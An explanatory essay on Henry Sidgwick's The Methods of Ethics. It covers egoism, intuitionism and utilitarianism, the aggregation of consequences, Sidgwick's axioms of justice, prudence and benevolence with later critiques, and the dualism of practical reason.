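# Sidgwick's Methods of Ethics and utilitarian replies to objections about comparing overall consequences

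## Sidgwick's book and the three methods

Henry Sidgwick (1838–1900) was an English moral philosopher who spent his career at Cambridge, where he became Knightbridge Professor of Moral Philosophy in 1883. His main work, *The Methods of Ethics*, was published in 1874 and reached its seventh edition in 1907. It compares three ways of deciding what one ought to do: pursuing one's own interest, following moral rules, and aiming at the happiness of everyone affected. Sidgwick defends utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total well-being, with everyone's well-being counted equally. But he admits that he cannot show self-interest to be any less rational, which troubled him deeply.

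Philosophers on both sides of the argument over utilitarianism rate the book highly. C. D. Broad, who later held Sidgwick's chair, thought it on the whole the best treatise on moral theory ever written, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henry Sidgwick* (2004) reports. John Rawls, who built his theory of justice as an alternative to utilitarianism, recommended the book as the clearest and most accessible statement of classical utilitarianism. Peter Singer, one of utilitarianism's main present-day defenders along with Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek, calls it "simply the best book on ethics ever written".

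### A question about a Fellowship

Sidgwick came to ethics partly by asking whether he could honestly keep his job. As a Fellow of Trinity College, he had to subscribe to the Thirty-Nine Articles, the Church of England's statement of doctrine, but during the 1860s he stopped believing in much of it. In 1867 he sent a draft pamphlet on the subject to John Stuart Mill, the best-known utilitarian of the day. Mill replied that nobody had yet given a rational and comprehensive treatment of the larger question of when the duty of truthfulness has exceptions, and he urged Sidgwick to take it on.

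It is easy to see why the problem would not stay small. If the duty of truthfulness is absolute, the doubting Fellow must go. If it gives way when enough good depends on it, somebody has to say how much good, and whose. Sidgwick resigned in 1869, and he later said that he did a good deal of the thinking behind the *Methods* while struggling with that decision. (He regained a full Fellowship in 1885. The first time, he remarked, he had sworn to drive away strange doctrine; this time he only had to promise to give back any College property.)

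Sidgwick also took a more theoretical route, which he describes in lecture notes that his editor printed after his death. He began as a follower of Mill, whose utilitarianism came as a relief from moral rules that he found doubtful and sometimes merely dogmatic. But Mill held both that each person does seek his own happiness and that each person ought to seek the general happiness, and Sidgwick gradually saw how far these aims diverge when duty requires a sacrifice. He imagined asking Mill whether the sacrifice was for his own happiness and, if not, why he should make it. Mill might call the sacrifice heroic, but Sidgwick did not want to be a hero who gives things up from blind habit, since "that kind of hero, however admirable, was certainly not a philosopher".

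Sidgwick set out to examine interest and duty methodically, and he organized the book accordingly. Book II deals with self-interest, Book III with moral rules and Book IV with utilitarianism. He wrote the chapters on moral rules first, imitating Aristotle's account of what "we" (Aristotle and his fellow Greeks) think about the virtues.

Sidgwick insisted that his aim was knowledge rather than edification. He wanted to bring the physicist's disinterested curiosity to ethics. J. B. Schneewind, who wrote the fullest twentieth-century commentary, concluded that it is a mistake to read the book primarily as a defence of utilitarianism. Schneewind is right about the book's official purpose, but Sidgwick was less neutral than this suggests. He told a reviewer in 1876 that he was trying to lead his reader to "Rational Utilitarianism".

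### What a method is

Sidgwick defines a method of ethics as any rational procedure by which we determine what individual human beings ought to do, or ought to try to bring about, by voluntary action. He says "individual" to exclude politics, which concerns how to constitute and govern a society.

An ultimate principle gives the final reason why an act is right, while a method is a way of finding out which act is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with a religious believer who holds that God wills the greatest happiness for everyone. She also holds that God has ordered the world so that people who sensibly pursue their own interests will promote the general happiness without trying to. She therefore leaves calculating everyone's happiness to God, and when she has to decide whether to take a job in another town, she asks only which choice will be better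 for her over her life. Her method is egoist, although the principle that justifies it is utilitarian.

Sidgwick gives the example of a man who believes that God or Nature gave us the ordinary moral rules because keeping them makes for general happiness. This man keeps his promises and treats the rule about promises as absolute. He does not use the utilitarian method, because he never reasons from acts to their effects on happiness, but it would be odd to say that he rejects the utilitarian principle. Sidgwick concludes that almost any method can be combined with almost any ultimate reason, given some connecting assumption that is often quite plausible.

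But if the woman deciding about the job stops accepting the connecting assumption that God has ordered the world in this way, she no longer has a guarantee that her interest and the general happiness favor the same choice. She must then give up her method or her principle, or find another way to join them.

### Egoism, intuitionism, utilitarianism

Egoism is the view that each person has most reason to do what is best for themselves over a whole life. In Sidgwick's more precise version, an egoist estimates the pleasure and pain that each course of action is likely to bring him, and chooses the one with the greatest surplus of pleasure over pain. Such a person need not be selfish in the everyday sense, because working for others is often a good way to be happy. Sidgwick defends including egoism in a book on ethics by pointing out that even its critics grant it a great deal. Joseph Butler,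 an eighteenth-century bishop who believed firmly in the authority of conscience, allowed that when we sit down "in a cool hour" we cannot justify any pursuit to ourselves, virtue included, unless we believe it will make us happier or at least not harm our happiness.

Intuitionism is the view that we know some moral truths directly, without inferring them from others. As a method, it means judging certain kinds of act to be right or wrong without considering their further consequences. For example, an intuitionist may keep a promise simply because it is a promise. Sidgwick distinguishes three forms. Perceptional intuitionists see directly that a particular act is right. Dogmatic intuitionists accept as axioms the general rules of common-sense morality, such as those about promises and truth-telling. Philosophical intuitionists look for deeper principles that explain those rules. Sidgwick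 counted himself among this third group, and he thought utilitarianism itself has to rest on a truth that we grasp directly.

Sidgwick defines utilitarianism as the theory that the objectively right conduct in any circumstances is whatever "will produce the greatest amount of happiness on the whole". He counts the happiness of everyone the conduct affects, including animals and future generations. The definition concerns what makes an act right, and it does not require people to act from universal benevolence all the time. If they produce more happiness by acting on affection or habit, those are the better motives on utilitarian grounds.

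Sidgwick thought utilitarianism was much closer in practice to intuitionism than to egoism, even though on his account egoism and utilitarianism both treat pleasure as the end and actions as means to it. He argued that common moral rules mostly promote general happiness, and that the serious conflict in ordinary minds is between self-interest and social duty, however one works out what social duty requires.

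Sidgwick observed that most people use a confused mixture of all these methods. A philosopher cannot do this, because the methods sometimes give contradictory answers. Sidgwick therefore adopts the fundamental postulate that where two methods conflict, "one or other of them must be modified or rejected".

### Why only three

People live for many things besides happiness and duty, but Sidgwick considers only those ends that people are prepared to defend as reasonable to seek for their own sake. This excludes fame, because although many have sacrificed health and happiness to it, as far as he knew no one had seriously maintained that it is worth having in itself. Its defenders say that fame makes a person happy, is a sign of excellence, or shows that the person has done society some good. This leaves two ends, happiness and the perfection of human nature. Sidgwick also considers the rules that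 people regard as binding whatever end they serve.

Happiness yields two methods, because one can aim at one's own or at everyone's. One could also aim at the happiness of a family or a nation, but Sidgwick thinks it arbitrary to stop there, except as a practical way of promoting one's own happiness or everyone's. Perfection could also be divided in this way, and in the first edition Sidgwick counted five methods, "but chiefly three". He combined the two perfectionist methods because no moralist tells people to sacrifice their own virtue for other people's. He then placed perfection under intuitionism, because he thought that virtue is the most valuable part of human excellence and consists largely in following the moral rules.

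Sidgwick does not add doing God's will to the list. If we learn God's will by revelation, he argues, it falls outside the study of ethics. If we have to work it out by reason, we will suppose that God wants our happiness, our perfection, or our obedience to moral rules, all of which are already on the list.

Critics have found this too quick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites several, including Alan Donagan, Terence Irwin and Thomas Hurka, who think that Sidgwick's way of setting up the comparison slants it against the alternatives. His list omits two important positions. The first, which W. D. Ross made famous in 1930, is that promising and truth-telling create real duties that can nonetheless be outweighed. The second is a form of perfectionism that aims to produce as much good as possible but counts knowledge or achievement as good in addition to pleasure. Sidgwick has to classify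 this second position as intuitionism, along with the views of people who refuse to calculate consequences at all. His defenders answer that he meant to cover only the methods that were live options in his time. That helps explain the omission of Ross's position, which came decades later, but does much less to explain the omission of perfectionism, which Sidgwick knew well. De Lazari-Radek and Singer also consider in their first chapter whether the limit of three methods kept any viable theory from a proper hearing, according to the chapter abstracts collected in *Summary of The Point of View of the Universe*.

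### Comparing overall consequences

Sidgwick describes the most direct form of the utilitarian method as comparing all the pleasures and pains that we can foresee as probable results of each alternative, and adopting the alternative that seems likely to lead to the greatest happiness on the whole. This means estimating what each person would gain or lose under each option, adding up the gains and losses, and choosing the option with the largest total.

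Suppose three neighbours own a yard together and can either pave it for parking or plant a garden. Ada and Bruno have cars, but Clara doesn't, and she sits in the yard most afternoons. The numbers stand for how much happier or unhappier each would be over the coming years than if they left the yard alone.

| | Pave | Plant |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | +6 | +1 |
| Bruno | +5 | +1 |
| Clara | −4 | +4 |
| Total | 7 | 6 |

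A utilitarian would pave. Egoists would each consider only their own row, so Ada and Bruno would choose paving and Clara would choose the garden. An intuitionist might not need the table, and would want to know whether Ada and Bruno had promised Clara a garden.

Nearly every objection to judging acts by their total consequences targets one of the steps. Some critics object to the measuring, because it is hard to believe that anyone can estimate another person's happiness precisely enough. If Clara's loss is 6 rather than 4, paving totals 5 and the garden has the higher total. Sidgwick accepts that the method assumes every pleasure and pain has a quantity we can know at least roughly. He also accepts that the results will be inexact, but says this is no reason to make them less accurate than the case allows.

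Other critics accept the numbers but object to aggregation, the adding of gains and losses across persons. Clara is 8 units worse off with paving than with a garden, while Ada is 5 better off and Bruno 4. Clara has more at stake than either of the others, and she loses only because the procedure adds their two smaller gains. No single person receives the combined gain of 9, and none of it goes to Clara.

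A critic may also accept the sum but deny that it should decide the matter. The promise may count for something apart from its effects on happiness, and it may matter that the garden leaves everyone better off while paving makes one person worse off. And if the corrected figures favour the garden, Bruno has to give up a parking space worth 5 to him for a garden worth 1. Some philosophers think morality should give him more freedom to favour his own interests.

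Sidgwick did not expect people to draw up such a table for every decision. He knew how unreliable the forecasts are, and he summarized his practical advice as generally following common-sense morality and departing from it only where the case against it is decisive even though the calculation is rough. The procedure does not depend on his view of what is good. Someone who thinks that knowledge matters as well as pleasure can put it in the table and still choose the largest total. Act consequentialism is the general view that the right act is the one with the best consequences, whatever makes consequences good.

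### De Lazari-Radek and Singer

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek is a Polish utilitarian philosopher at the University of Lodz. Peter Singer, an Australian who taught for many years at Princeton, is best known for his writing on animals and global poverty. Singer long held that what is good for people is having their preferences satisfied, but he now accepts Sidgwick's hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad in itself. De Lazari-Radek and Singer defend Sidgwick's general approach but correct it on one point, because they think reason favours the general good over self-interest.

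Their first joint article, "Secrecy in Consequentialism" (2010), defends esoteric morality, Sidgwick's claim that it can be right to do or advise in secret what it would be wrong to do or advise openly. In "The Objectivity of Ethics and the Unity of Practical Reason" (*Ethics*, 2012), they argue from the evolutionary origins of our moral beliefs that egoism lacks the rational standing Sidgwick gave it. "How Much More Demanding is Utilitarianism than Common Sense Morality?" followed in 2013. Their book *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), which takes its title from a phrase of Sidgwick's, examines the *Methods* topic by topic and tests its arguments against recent philosophy. In a 2016 reply to critics, they conceded to Roger Crisp, another Sidgwick scholar, that pleasure may be a single kind of feeling. They wrote *Utilitarianism: A Very Short Introduction* (2017) for general readers,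 and "Parfit on Act Consequentialism" (2021) for a volume on the legacy of Derek Parfit, the Oxford philosopher who shared their admiration for Sidgwick.

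## How Sidgwick argues from common sense to utilitarian axioms

Sidgwick reaches utilitarianism through intuitionism, which most people see as its rival. He grants that we know some moral truths directly and asks which ones. He treats perceptional, dogmatic and philosophical intuitionism as stages, and thinks people move on from the first two because neither satisfies them.

### Why judging case by case is not enough

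At the perceptional stage, people judge each act by conscience as it comes up. If this were reliable, Sidgwick points out, nobody would have any practical need for general rules. But he observes that most people who try it sometimes consult their conscience sincerely and see nothing clearly. Their judgments of the same conduct also change over time, though they have learned nothing important about it, and people who seem just as competent condemn what they approve.

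So they move on to the dogmatic stage and rely on general rules, which they can use to check single judgments. Sidgwick counts them as intuitionists only if they see for themselves that a rule is binding, rather than following it on authority, for example because a priest told them to.

Even if someone defined all the rules so well that they never conflicted and covered every case, Sidgwick thinks a philosopher would still want to know why we have these rules and no others. Without an answer, the code looks like "an accidental aggregate of precepts". Looking for that answer leads to the philosophical stage, where one still accepts most of common-sense morality but wants principles more certain than its rules.

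### The four conditions

Many opinions seem certain only because we have heard them so often. Sidgwick therefore sets four conditions that a proposition must meet to have the highest certainty we can attain:

1. Its terms must be clear and precise.
2. Careful reflection must confirm that it is self-evident.
3. It must be consistent with the other propositions we accept as self-evident.
4. Other people must not deny it, unless we have more reason to suspect error in them than in ourselves.

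Sidgwick uses etiquette to show why reflection is needed. People often see what is polite as quickly and clearly as they see what is right. But when they think about it, they admit that manners ultimately depend on the custom of polite society. Some of our moral rules may also come from custom, and we can also mistake strong feelings for insight.

In *Sidgwick on Consequentialism and Deontology*, Hurka asks why the other conditions are needed if reflection alone can establish that a proposition is self-evident. He suggests that reflection shows only that the proposition really strikes you as true once you understand it. You could still be wrong, as you can be about a stick that looks bent, so you also need to check the proposition against your other beliefs and other people's.

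The condition about other people is demanding. If someone denies what I affirm, and I have no more reason to suspect her of error than myself, Sidgwick thinks comparing our judgments must leave me neutral for the time being. I may still find my view obvious whenever I consider it, but he does not count that as scientific certainty.

Mariko Nakano-Okuno's *Sidgwick and Contemporary Utilitarianism* adds a fifth condition, that the proposition must not be a tautology. Sidgwick uses this test without listing it. Shaver notes in *Sidgwick's Axioms and Consequentialism* that Sidgwick mocks "sham-axioms" such as the claim that it is right to act rationally, which is a tautology because he takes "right" and "rational" to mean the same.

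### What happens to promises

Sidgwick thinks that if any ordinary moral rule is an axiom, it is the rule that we ought to keep our promises. The rule needs some clarifying, but he does not count that against it, because most people cannot define a circle either, yet they accept the definition once someone explains it. In the same way, he expects everyone to accept that both parties must understand a promise in the same sense, that the person who received it can cancel it, and that it cannot override definite earlier obligations.

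After that the agreement breaks down. Say I have promised to lend a friend my cottage for August. Am I still bound if he misled me about why he wanted it, or if he threatened me? What if my sister has since fallen ill and needs somewhere to stay, or if I now see that lending it will hurt me far more than it helps him? Sidgwick raises questions like these and finds that conscientious people answer them differently. He thinks some of the answers could get majority support, but none could get a clear consensus.

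Nearly everyone agrees with the rule "keep your promises", and it seems self-evident, but it is vague and conflicts with other duties. If its defender adds enough exceptions to make it precise and consistent, it no longer seems self-evident and people stop agreeing. Sidgwick says that our original confidence then "changes into hesitation and perplexity".

One of Sidgwick's hard cases, close to his own experience, concerns promises that people must make in a fixed form of words to obtain an office, as Fellows did when they subscribed to the Thirty-Nine Articles. He could get no clear answer from common sense about whether such a promise binds them to what the words would mean now, to what they meant when they were written, or to the looser sense in which many people have come to take them.

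Sidgwick also asks why promises bind. If I merely announce that I will give up alcohol for a year and have a drink a week later, people will at worst laugh at me, but if I have pledged to abstain, they will call me untrustworthy. He concludes that the duty comes from the expectations I have deliberately raised in others. If so, its strength seems to depend on how much harm I do by disappointing them, and we become reluctant to insist on a promise when keeping it would clearly do more harm than breaking it.

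Most people accept lying to children, invalids and robbers, and Sidgwick thinks they usually decide when lying is acceptable by considering its effects. After examining justice, gratitude and the other virtues as well, he reports that he has found no axiom in any of them.

### The three axioms

Sidgwick concluded that some ethical principles are self-evident. In the first edition, he approached the question by commenting on other moralists. He revised the chapter for the second edition, in 1877, to state his own opinions more directly. In the seventh edition, he gives axioms of justice, prudence and benevolence.

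Sidgwick's axiom of justice holds that if a kind of conduct is right or wrong for me but not for someone else, this must be "on the ground of some difference between the two cases", beyond the mere fact "that I and he are different persons". He regards this as the element of truth in the Golden Rule. If I treat you in a way that I would complain of being treated, I have to point to some relevant difference between us, but the axiom leaves open which differences are relevant.

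Sidgwick's axiom of prudence is that "Hereafter as such is to be regarded neither less nor more than Now." A person may prefer a pleasure today to one next year because today's is more certain, or next year's because they will be better able to enjoy it. But the date alone gives them no reason to prefer either.

Sidgwick derives the axiom of benevolence from two others. The first is that, from what he calls the point of view of the Universe, "the good of any one individual is of no more importance" than anyone else's, unless there is some special reason to expect more good in one case than in the other. The second is that, as a rational being, "I am bound to aim at good generally", as far as I can achieve it, and "not merely at a particular part of it". He concludes that each person has a moral duty "to regard the good of any other individual as much as his own", unless he judges it "to be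 less, when impartially viewed", or "less certainly knowable or ...".

Prudence and benevolence both depend on thinking of good as a quantity made up of parts. My good over a lifetime consists of the goods of its moments, and universal good consists of the goods of individuals. Just as I should not favour one moment merely because it is the present one, I should not favour one person merely because he is me. Sidgwick finds the resulting principles as evident as the mathematical axiom that adding equals to equals gives equals, whereas "I ought to keep my promises" seems to him to need justification.

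Sidgwick admits that ordinary morality seems to ask for less than this, since people mostly look after those close to them. But he thinks that doing so is usually the best way to promote everyone's good. He also imagines asking a "plain man" whether it would be morally right to pursue his own happiness if this would certainly sacrifice someone else's greater happiness and benefit nobody else. Sidgwick is confident that the man would immediately say no.

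### From equal importance to the greatest total

Sidgwick soon announces that his search for clear intuitions has brought him to the fundamental principle of utilitarianism. Shaver, who examines the argument premise by premise, shows how much still has to be added. The full chain runs roughly like this:

1. From the point of view of the universe, equal amounts of good matter equally, whoever has them.
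2. I ought to aim at good generally.
3. So I ought to regard anyone else's good as much as my own.
4. I ought to prefer more good to less.
5. No other self-evident principle limits this duty.
6. So I ought to produce the greatest total good.
7. Pleasure is the only thing good in itself, and pain the only thing bad in itself.
8. So I ought to produce the greatest total surplus of pleasure over pain.

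The shared yard example shows why the extra steps matter. Once Bruno accepts step 3, he must count Clara's loss of 4 as heavily as he would count the same loss to himself. But step 3 alone does not require him to pave. The garden makes everyone better off, and he might think its total of 6 is good enough compared with paving's 7, unless he also accepts step 4. If he has promised Clara a garden, he needs step 5 before he can set the promise aside. Step 7 matters because the table leaves something out if the beauty of a garden is good apart from the pleasure people take in it.

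Shaver thinks Sidgwick assumes step 4. On his reading, Sidgwick takes for granted that a person should seek the greatest good over his own life, and equal regard for others then extends the same attitude to everyone. Sidgwick is more careful about step 5. In a later chapter, he concedes that against an intuitionist his reasoning establishes benevolence only as "one moral axiom", and does not prove that it is "sole or supreme". For that he relies on his long review of promises, justice and other rules, which was meant to show that they have only subordinate validity.

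Sidgwick also uses the axiom of benevolence to repair Mill's proof of utilitarianism. Mill argued that each person desires his own happiness, and that the general happiness is therefore a good to the aggregate of persons. Sidgwick replies that if each of us desires only our own part of the general happiness, nobody desires the whole, and an aggregate of people cannot have a desire that none of its members has. He thinks Mill needs something like rational benevolence to fill this gap.

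### Adding hedonism

The three axioms do not identify good with pleasure. Sidgwick says that if knowledge, beauty or virtue were good in themselves, benevolence would require us to promote them as well as happiness. He therefore argues for hedonism separately, again appealing to both reflection and common sense.

On reflection, Sidgwick cannot see that knowing a truth is valuable apart from the feelings that come with it. He also thinks common sense praises knowledge, beauty and freedom roughly in proportion to the happiness they produce. He asks how anyone who rejects hedonism would decide how much happiness to give up for truth, or how much truth for beauty, and says he has found no systematic answer that deserves serious consideration.

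Sidgwick acknowledges that the appeal to common sense cannot be conclusive, because "several cultivated persons" value knowledge and art for their own sake. The admission is awkward, since he has just rejected a list of moral rules partly because thoughtful people disagreed about them. His former student G. E. Moore also attacked the appeal to reflection. In the chapter *Hedonism* of *Principia Ethica*, Moore objected that Sidgwick had not put the question fairly, because even if beauty has no value when nobody is aware of it, the enjoyment of something beautiful may still be worth more than the pleasure it contains.

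Hedonism also helps to settle whose good counts. Sidgwick includes every being that can feel pleasure or pain, but Nakano-Okuno doubts that his premises justify this. She says she can hardly imagine what it is like to be a fly or a cockroach. She might therefore decline to call their feelings desirable, and then do the same for fish and birds.

Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016), in *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, accept that the axiom of justice does not settle which beings we must consider, since it leaves open which differences between individuals justify treating them differently. The axiom of benevolence does not settle this alone either. It requires us to care about whatever good other beings can have, but if only the autonomous acts of moral agents had value, it would give us no reason to care about a dog. We have a reason once we add that pleasure is good and pain is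 bad. Whether we have the same reason to care about a cockroach depends on whether it feels anything, and they think we should find that out by studying its anatomy and behaviour, regardless of what we can imagine. They point out that Nakano-Okuno's test would include dogs and cats but exclude pigs, though they know of no scientific grounds for thinking that pigs are less able to feel.

This answers the doubt, and it requires a weaker assumption than hedonism. Someone who values knowledge as well as pleasure can include animals for the same reason, if she agrees that an animal's pain is bad.

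### Duties that hold other things equal

Hurka's main criticism concerns step 5. He thinks Sidgwick never properly grasped the idea of a prima facie duty, a duty that holds other things equal, which W. D. Ross later introduced. Suppose you have promised to meet a friend and on the way come across an accident whose victims you can help. Ross thinks you should stop and help, because the duty to help outweighs the promise. The promise still counts, so you should feel some compunction about breaking it and may owe your friend something to make up for it.

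If common-sense duties are of this kind, much of Sidgwick's case against them fails. He treats a conflict between two rules as proof that at least one of them needs correcting. But you can consistently have one reason to meet your friend and a stronger reason to help the injured. Exceptions also don't show that we decide by consequences alone. In Hurka's example, you have harmed someone and can give a benefit either to her or to a stranger. Most people think she has first claim even if the stranger would gain somewhat more, but they would change their minds if you could save the stranger's life. So the duty to compensate has limits, but it is more than a way of producing the most happiness.

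Hurka also accuses Sidgwick of a double standard. Sidgwick complains that nobody can weigh conflicting duties precisely, yet he admits that he can compare even his own pleasures only roughly, and treats this as a practical inconvenience. Hurka grants that another of Sidgwick's objections is stronger. If it is self-evident that promises bind, we should be able to see exactly what counts as a binding promise, and often we cannot. But similar questions arise about Sidgwick's own principle, such as whether to maximize the total good or the average.

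Hurka then applies the four conditions to the axioms themselves. To support utilitarianism, benevolence has to settle what we ought to do all things considered. But as evidence of agreement, Sidgwick cites only two philosophers, Samuel Clarke and Immanuel Kant, and Kant did not think we should always do whatever produces the most good. He accepted benevolence as one duty among others. Hurka also doubts Sidgwick's claim about the plain man's unhesitating answer, for which Sidgwick gives no evidence, and notes that Parfit calls it "simply false". The weak form of benevolence may win general agreement, but utilitarianism needs the strong form, which many people reject.

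Shaver defends Sidgwick by reading the axioms in the weak form throughout. Ross thought it self-evident that we have a prima facie duty to produce as much good as we can, so on this reading he and Sidgwick do not disagree about benevolence. The argument for utilitarianism then depends on showing that no other duty passes the tests. Hurka replies that weak axioms would not give definite verdicts, which is the fault Sidgwick found in common-sense rules. He adds that they would not conflict with each other as Sidgwick says prudence and benevolence do.

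Shaver's reading fits Sidgwick's remark about "one moral axiom", but it relies heavily on the review of common-sense rules. If benevolence can be outweighed and still be an axiom, so can the duty to keep promises. Shaver accepts that the charge of unfairness is clearly justified in some cases. To defeat Ross, a utilitarian needs a further reason to think that promises have no weight of their own.

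Singer and de Lazari-Radek offer two reasons to prefer utilitarianism to Ross's view. The first is that utilitarianism can, at least in principle, give a definite answer when duties conflict, whereas Ross can only tell us to judge in each case which duty is weightier. Roger Crisp objects that hedonists face a similar problem because they have to weigh pleasure against pain, and Singer and de Lazari-Radek are no longer sure they can answer him. Hurka's discussion suggests a deeper difficulty. Ross thought there was always a truth about which duty was stronger, even though we often cannot know it, and our ignorance doesn't seem to be a reason to think his theory false. A rule can also give definite answers without being plausible, as "Always obey the oldest person in the room" would.

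Their second reply is stronger. Ross takes the main moral convictions of "the plain man" to be "knowledge from the start", which philosophers should not try to prove or disprove. Singer and de Lazari-Radek see no reason to trust these convictions that much, since many of them may come from our evolution or our culture. But if the plain man's convictions about promises are not knowledge, Singer and de Lazari-Radek cannot rely much on his agreement with Sidgwick's axiom of benevolence to support it.

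### Foundations or reflective equilibrium

Two readings of Sidgwick's method, which Skelton (2010) sets out in *Henry Sidgwick’s Moral Epistemology*, also differ on how far to trust ordinary convictions. Rawls thought Sidgwick was seeking what Rawls calls reflective equilibrium, where one adjusts general principles and particular judgments until they fit each other. On this reading, the case for utilitarianism is that it explains and organizes common-sense morality better than its competitors. Singer reads Sidgwick as a foundationalist who justifies utilitarianism by self-evident propositions that do not depend on such a fit.

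The *Methods* supports both readings. Sidgwick says that a philosopher should tell people "what they ought to think, rather than what they do think", which fits Singer's reading. Yet he considers the proof of utilitarianism as complete as it can be only after he has also shown how the principle supports and systematizes ordinary moral rules. He explains that nobody can prove a first principle from something more basic, and that an argument addressed to an intuitionist has to start from rules the intuitionist accepts, grant them some validity, and then show that they need a further principle to complete them.

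This lets a foundationalist treat the appeal to common sense as a way of persuading people who do not yet see the axioms for themselves. I think this is the better reading of the order of the argument, but it leaves out the fourth condition. Sidgwick thought disagreement among competent judges should lower our confidence even in what seems self-evident, so he could not regard other people's convictions merely as obstacles to persuasion.

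The choice matters when a conviction persists after reflection. Suppose a woman is sure, after long thought, that she should keep a promise to her dying father, although breaking it would produce slightly more happiness. On Rawls's method, her conviction is evidence, and the utilitarian principle may have to give way to it. Singer would first ask whether her conviction rests on anything that could meet Sidgwick's four conditions.

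## The dualism of practical reason

Sidgwick could not reconcile utilitarianism with his conviction that a person acts reasonably in seeking his own happiness. The conviction persisted however long he reflected, and he could neither refute it nor show that the axiom of universal benevolence overrides it. He called this conflict the dualism of practical reason. Roberts notes in *A Fundamental Contradiction in Sidgwick's The Methods of Ethics* that it is also what Sidgwick meant by "the profoundest problem in Ethics".

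The problem has four premises:

1. It is rational for each person to seek their own greatest good.
2. It is rational for each person to seek the greatest good of all.
3. Sometimes no single act does both.
4. Nothing in reason ranks either aim above the other.

Suppose Ruth, a doctor, is offered a twenty-year post running a clinic in a remote district, and nobody else will take it. If she goes, she must leave her partner, her friends and her choir, and do hard work among people she may never feel close to. Her own happiness over those years would be 100 if she stays and 40 if she goes. If she goes, her partner and friends would lose 40 between them, and her patients would gain 500. Universal benevolence requires her to go, because total happiness would be 400 higher, but egoism requires her to stay, because she would be 60 better off.

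The problem does not depend on hedonism. If Ruth's good includes knowledge or friendship as well as pleasure, she may still have to give up much of it for her patients.

### Why Sidgwick could not dismiss egoism

The axiom of prudence does not establish the first premise. Ruth can care equally about every year of her life, as the axiom requires, and still go to the clinic. Skorupski (2001), in *Three Methods and a Dualism*, complains that Sidgwick never properly formulates the egoist's principle, and that most of his attempts only rule out caring less about a time because of its date.

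Kant did not help him reject egoism either. Sidgwick was impressed by Kant's principle that whatever is right for me must be right for everyone in similar circumstances, but he saw that an egoist can accept it. Ruth only has to agree that any other doctor in her position should also stay at home. Sidgwick wrote that the rationality of self-regard seemed to him "as undeniable as the rationality of self-sacrifice". He then found that Butler had already recognized two authorities in human nature, self-love and conscience.

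Sidgwick gives his main argument in the concluding chapter of the *Methods*. If Ruth claims that her happiness is good from the point of view of the universe, he can answer that the same amount of happiness in a patient is just as good. But if she claims only that her happiness is the rational aim for her, his answer does not apply, because she has said nothing about universal good.

Sidgwick thinks common sense supports her in this. He calls the distinction between one individual and another "real and fundamental", and says that anyone who denied this would be going against common sense. Each of us is therefore concerned with the quality of our own existence in an important sense in which we are not concerned with anyone else's. He does not see how anyone could prove that this distinction is not also fundamental in deciding what an individual should ultimately aim at. (Rawls and Robert Nozick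 later used the same distinction against adding up gains and losses across persons.)

A utilitarian can agree that Ruth's life is hers and that nobody else will live through her twenty lonely years. It does not follow that she has more reason to prevent her own loneliness than to prevent a patient's pain. Sidgwick argues only that nobody can prove that she does not, which leaves egoism unrefuted but does not show that it is true.

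Sidgwick rests the positive claim on conviction. He says that someone who finds benevolence self-evident may still think it irrational to sacrifice his own happiness to any other end. He calls this, on the whole, the view of common sense, and he shares it. But he is also confident that the plain man would call it morally wrong to pursue his own happiness when this means sacrificing someone else's greater happiness. Since Sidgwick takes "right" and "rational" to mean the same, on his account common sense supports both sides.

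### Sympathy and the sanctions

If Ruth is not convinced by the argument for benevolence, a utilitarian can deny the third premise by trying to show that going to the clinic is in her own interest. Earlier utilitarians relied heavily on sanctions, their term for the pleasures and pains that motivate people to do their duty. Harrison (2001), in *The Sanctions of Utilitarianism*, traces the term to Jeremy Bentham, who wanted legislators to use punishments and rewards so that self-interested people would promote the general happiness. Mill put more weight on internal sanctions, such as conscience and fellow feeling.

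Sidgwick thought sanctions usually made duty and interest agree, but not always. No law requires Ruth to take the post. If her friends would blame her for deserting her partner, public opinion gives her a reason to stay. Sidgwick notes that utilitarianism demands more self-sacrifice than common-sense morality, and that people who break accepted rules for the general good must expect disapproval.

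Ruth also has a conscience. If guilt would take 15 from her total for staying, and the satisfaction of helping would add 10 to her total for going, the totals become 85 and 50, so she is still 35 better off at home. Some people would feel more guilt than this. But conscience has to outweigh the loss for everyone, including a soldier whose duty is to face a certain and painful death that he could avoid with little loss of reputation. Sidgwick points out that the soldier would gain by dying only if remorse would make the whole rest of his life worthless. He thinks it extravagant to suppose that most people feel so strongly.

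Plato had defended the virtuous life as a whole, arguing that a virtuous person's reason governs their passions and gives them peace of mind. Sidgwick replies that a rational egoist controls her passions too. An egoist might still be happiest if she came to love virtue so completely that she no longer asked what she gave up for it. Sidgwick thinks she cannot do this while she remains an egoist, because she can always reconsider when virtue demands an extreme sacrifice. She might be happier overall if she gave up her egoism. He is inclined to believe this of people with unusually refined moral feelings, but not of most people.

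Sidgwick objects to Mill's appeal to sympathy on different grounds, accusing him of confusing two effects of sympathy. Sympathy gives us pleasure in other people's happiness, which an egoist should count, but it also gives us impulses to help that can be much stronger than the pleasure we get from acting on them. If sympathy moves Ruth to go, this does not show that she will be happier there. Even if people someday became so sympathetic that they never put themselves before the general good, Sidgwick says, this would not make their behaviour reasonable from an egoist's point of view.

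Sidgwick did not underrate sympathy. He thought selfishness was flagrantly imprudent, because people who think constantly about their own happiness soon tire of their pleasures. But he also observed that we sympathize most keenly with a few people close to us. The more sympathetic Ruth is, the more it may hurt her to leave her partner. Her sympathy will often be painful at the clinic too, because she can only partly relieve her patients' suffering.

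Sidgwick could imagine a Utopia in which duty and interest always coincided, because the law detected and punished every offence and everyone agreed about morality. A utilitarian should try to move society towards this, but Ruth has to decide in society as it is.

### What God would change

A just God could remove the conflict. If God wants the greatest happiness for everyone and adequately rewards those who promote it, going to the clinic is also best for Ruth. Once her conscience is taken into account, the reward must be more than 35. In a footnote to the first edition, Sidgwick adds that the reward need not come from a personal God. An impersonal law attaching rewards to right conduct would be enough, and he understood enlightened Buddhists to believe in such a law.

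Sidgwick did not think ethics could show that such a God or law exists. It seemed to him as certain as any axiom of arithmetic that he should do what ultimately promotes universal happiness, but he found no similar intuition that someone would reward him for it. He wanted virtue to be rewarded, but he did not treat this desire as evidence that it would be, because in our experience a large proportion of human desires end in disappointment.

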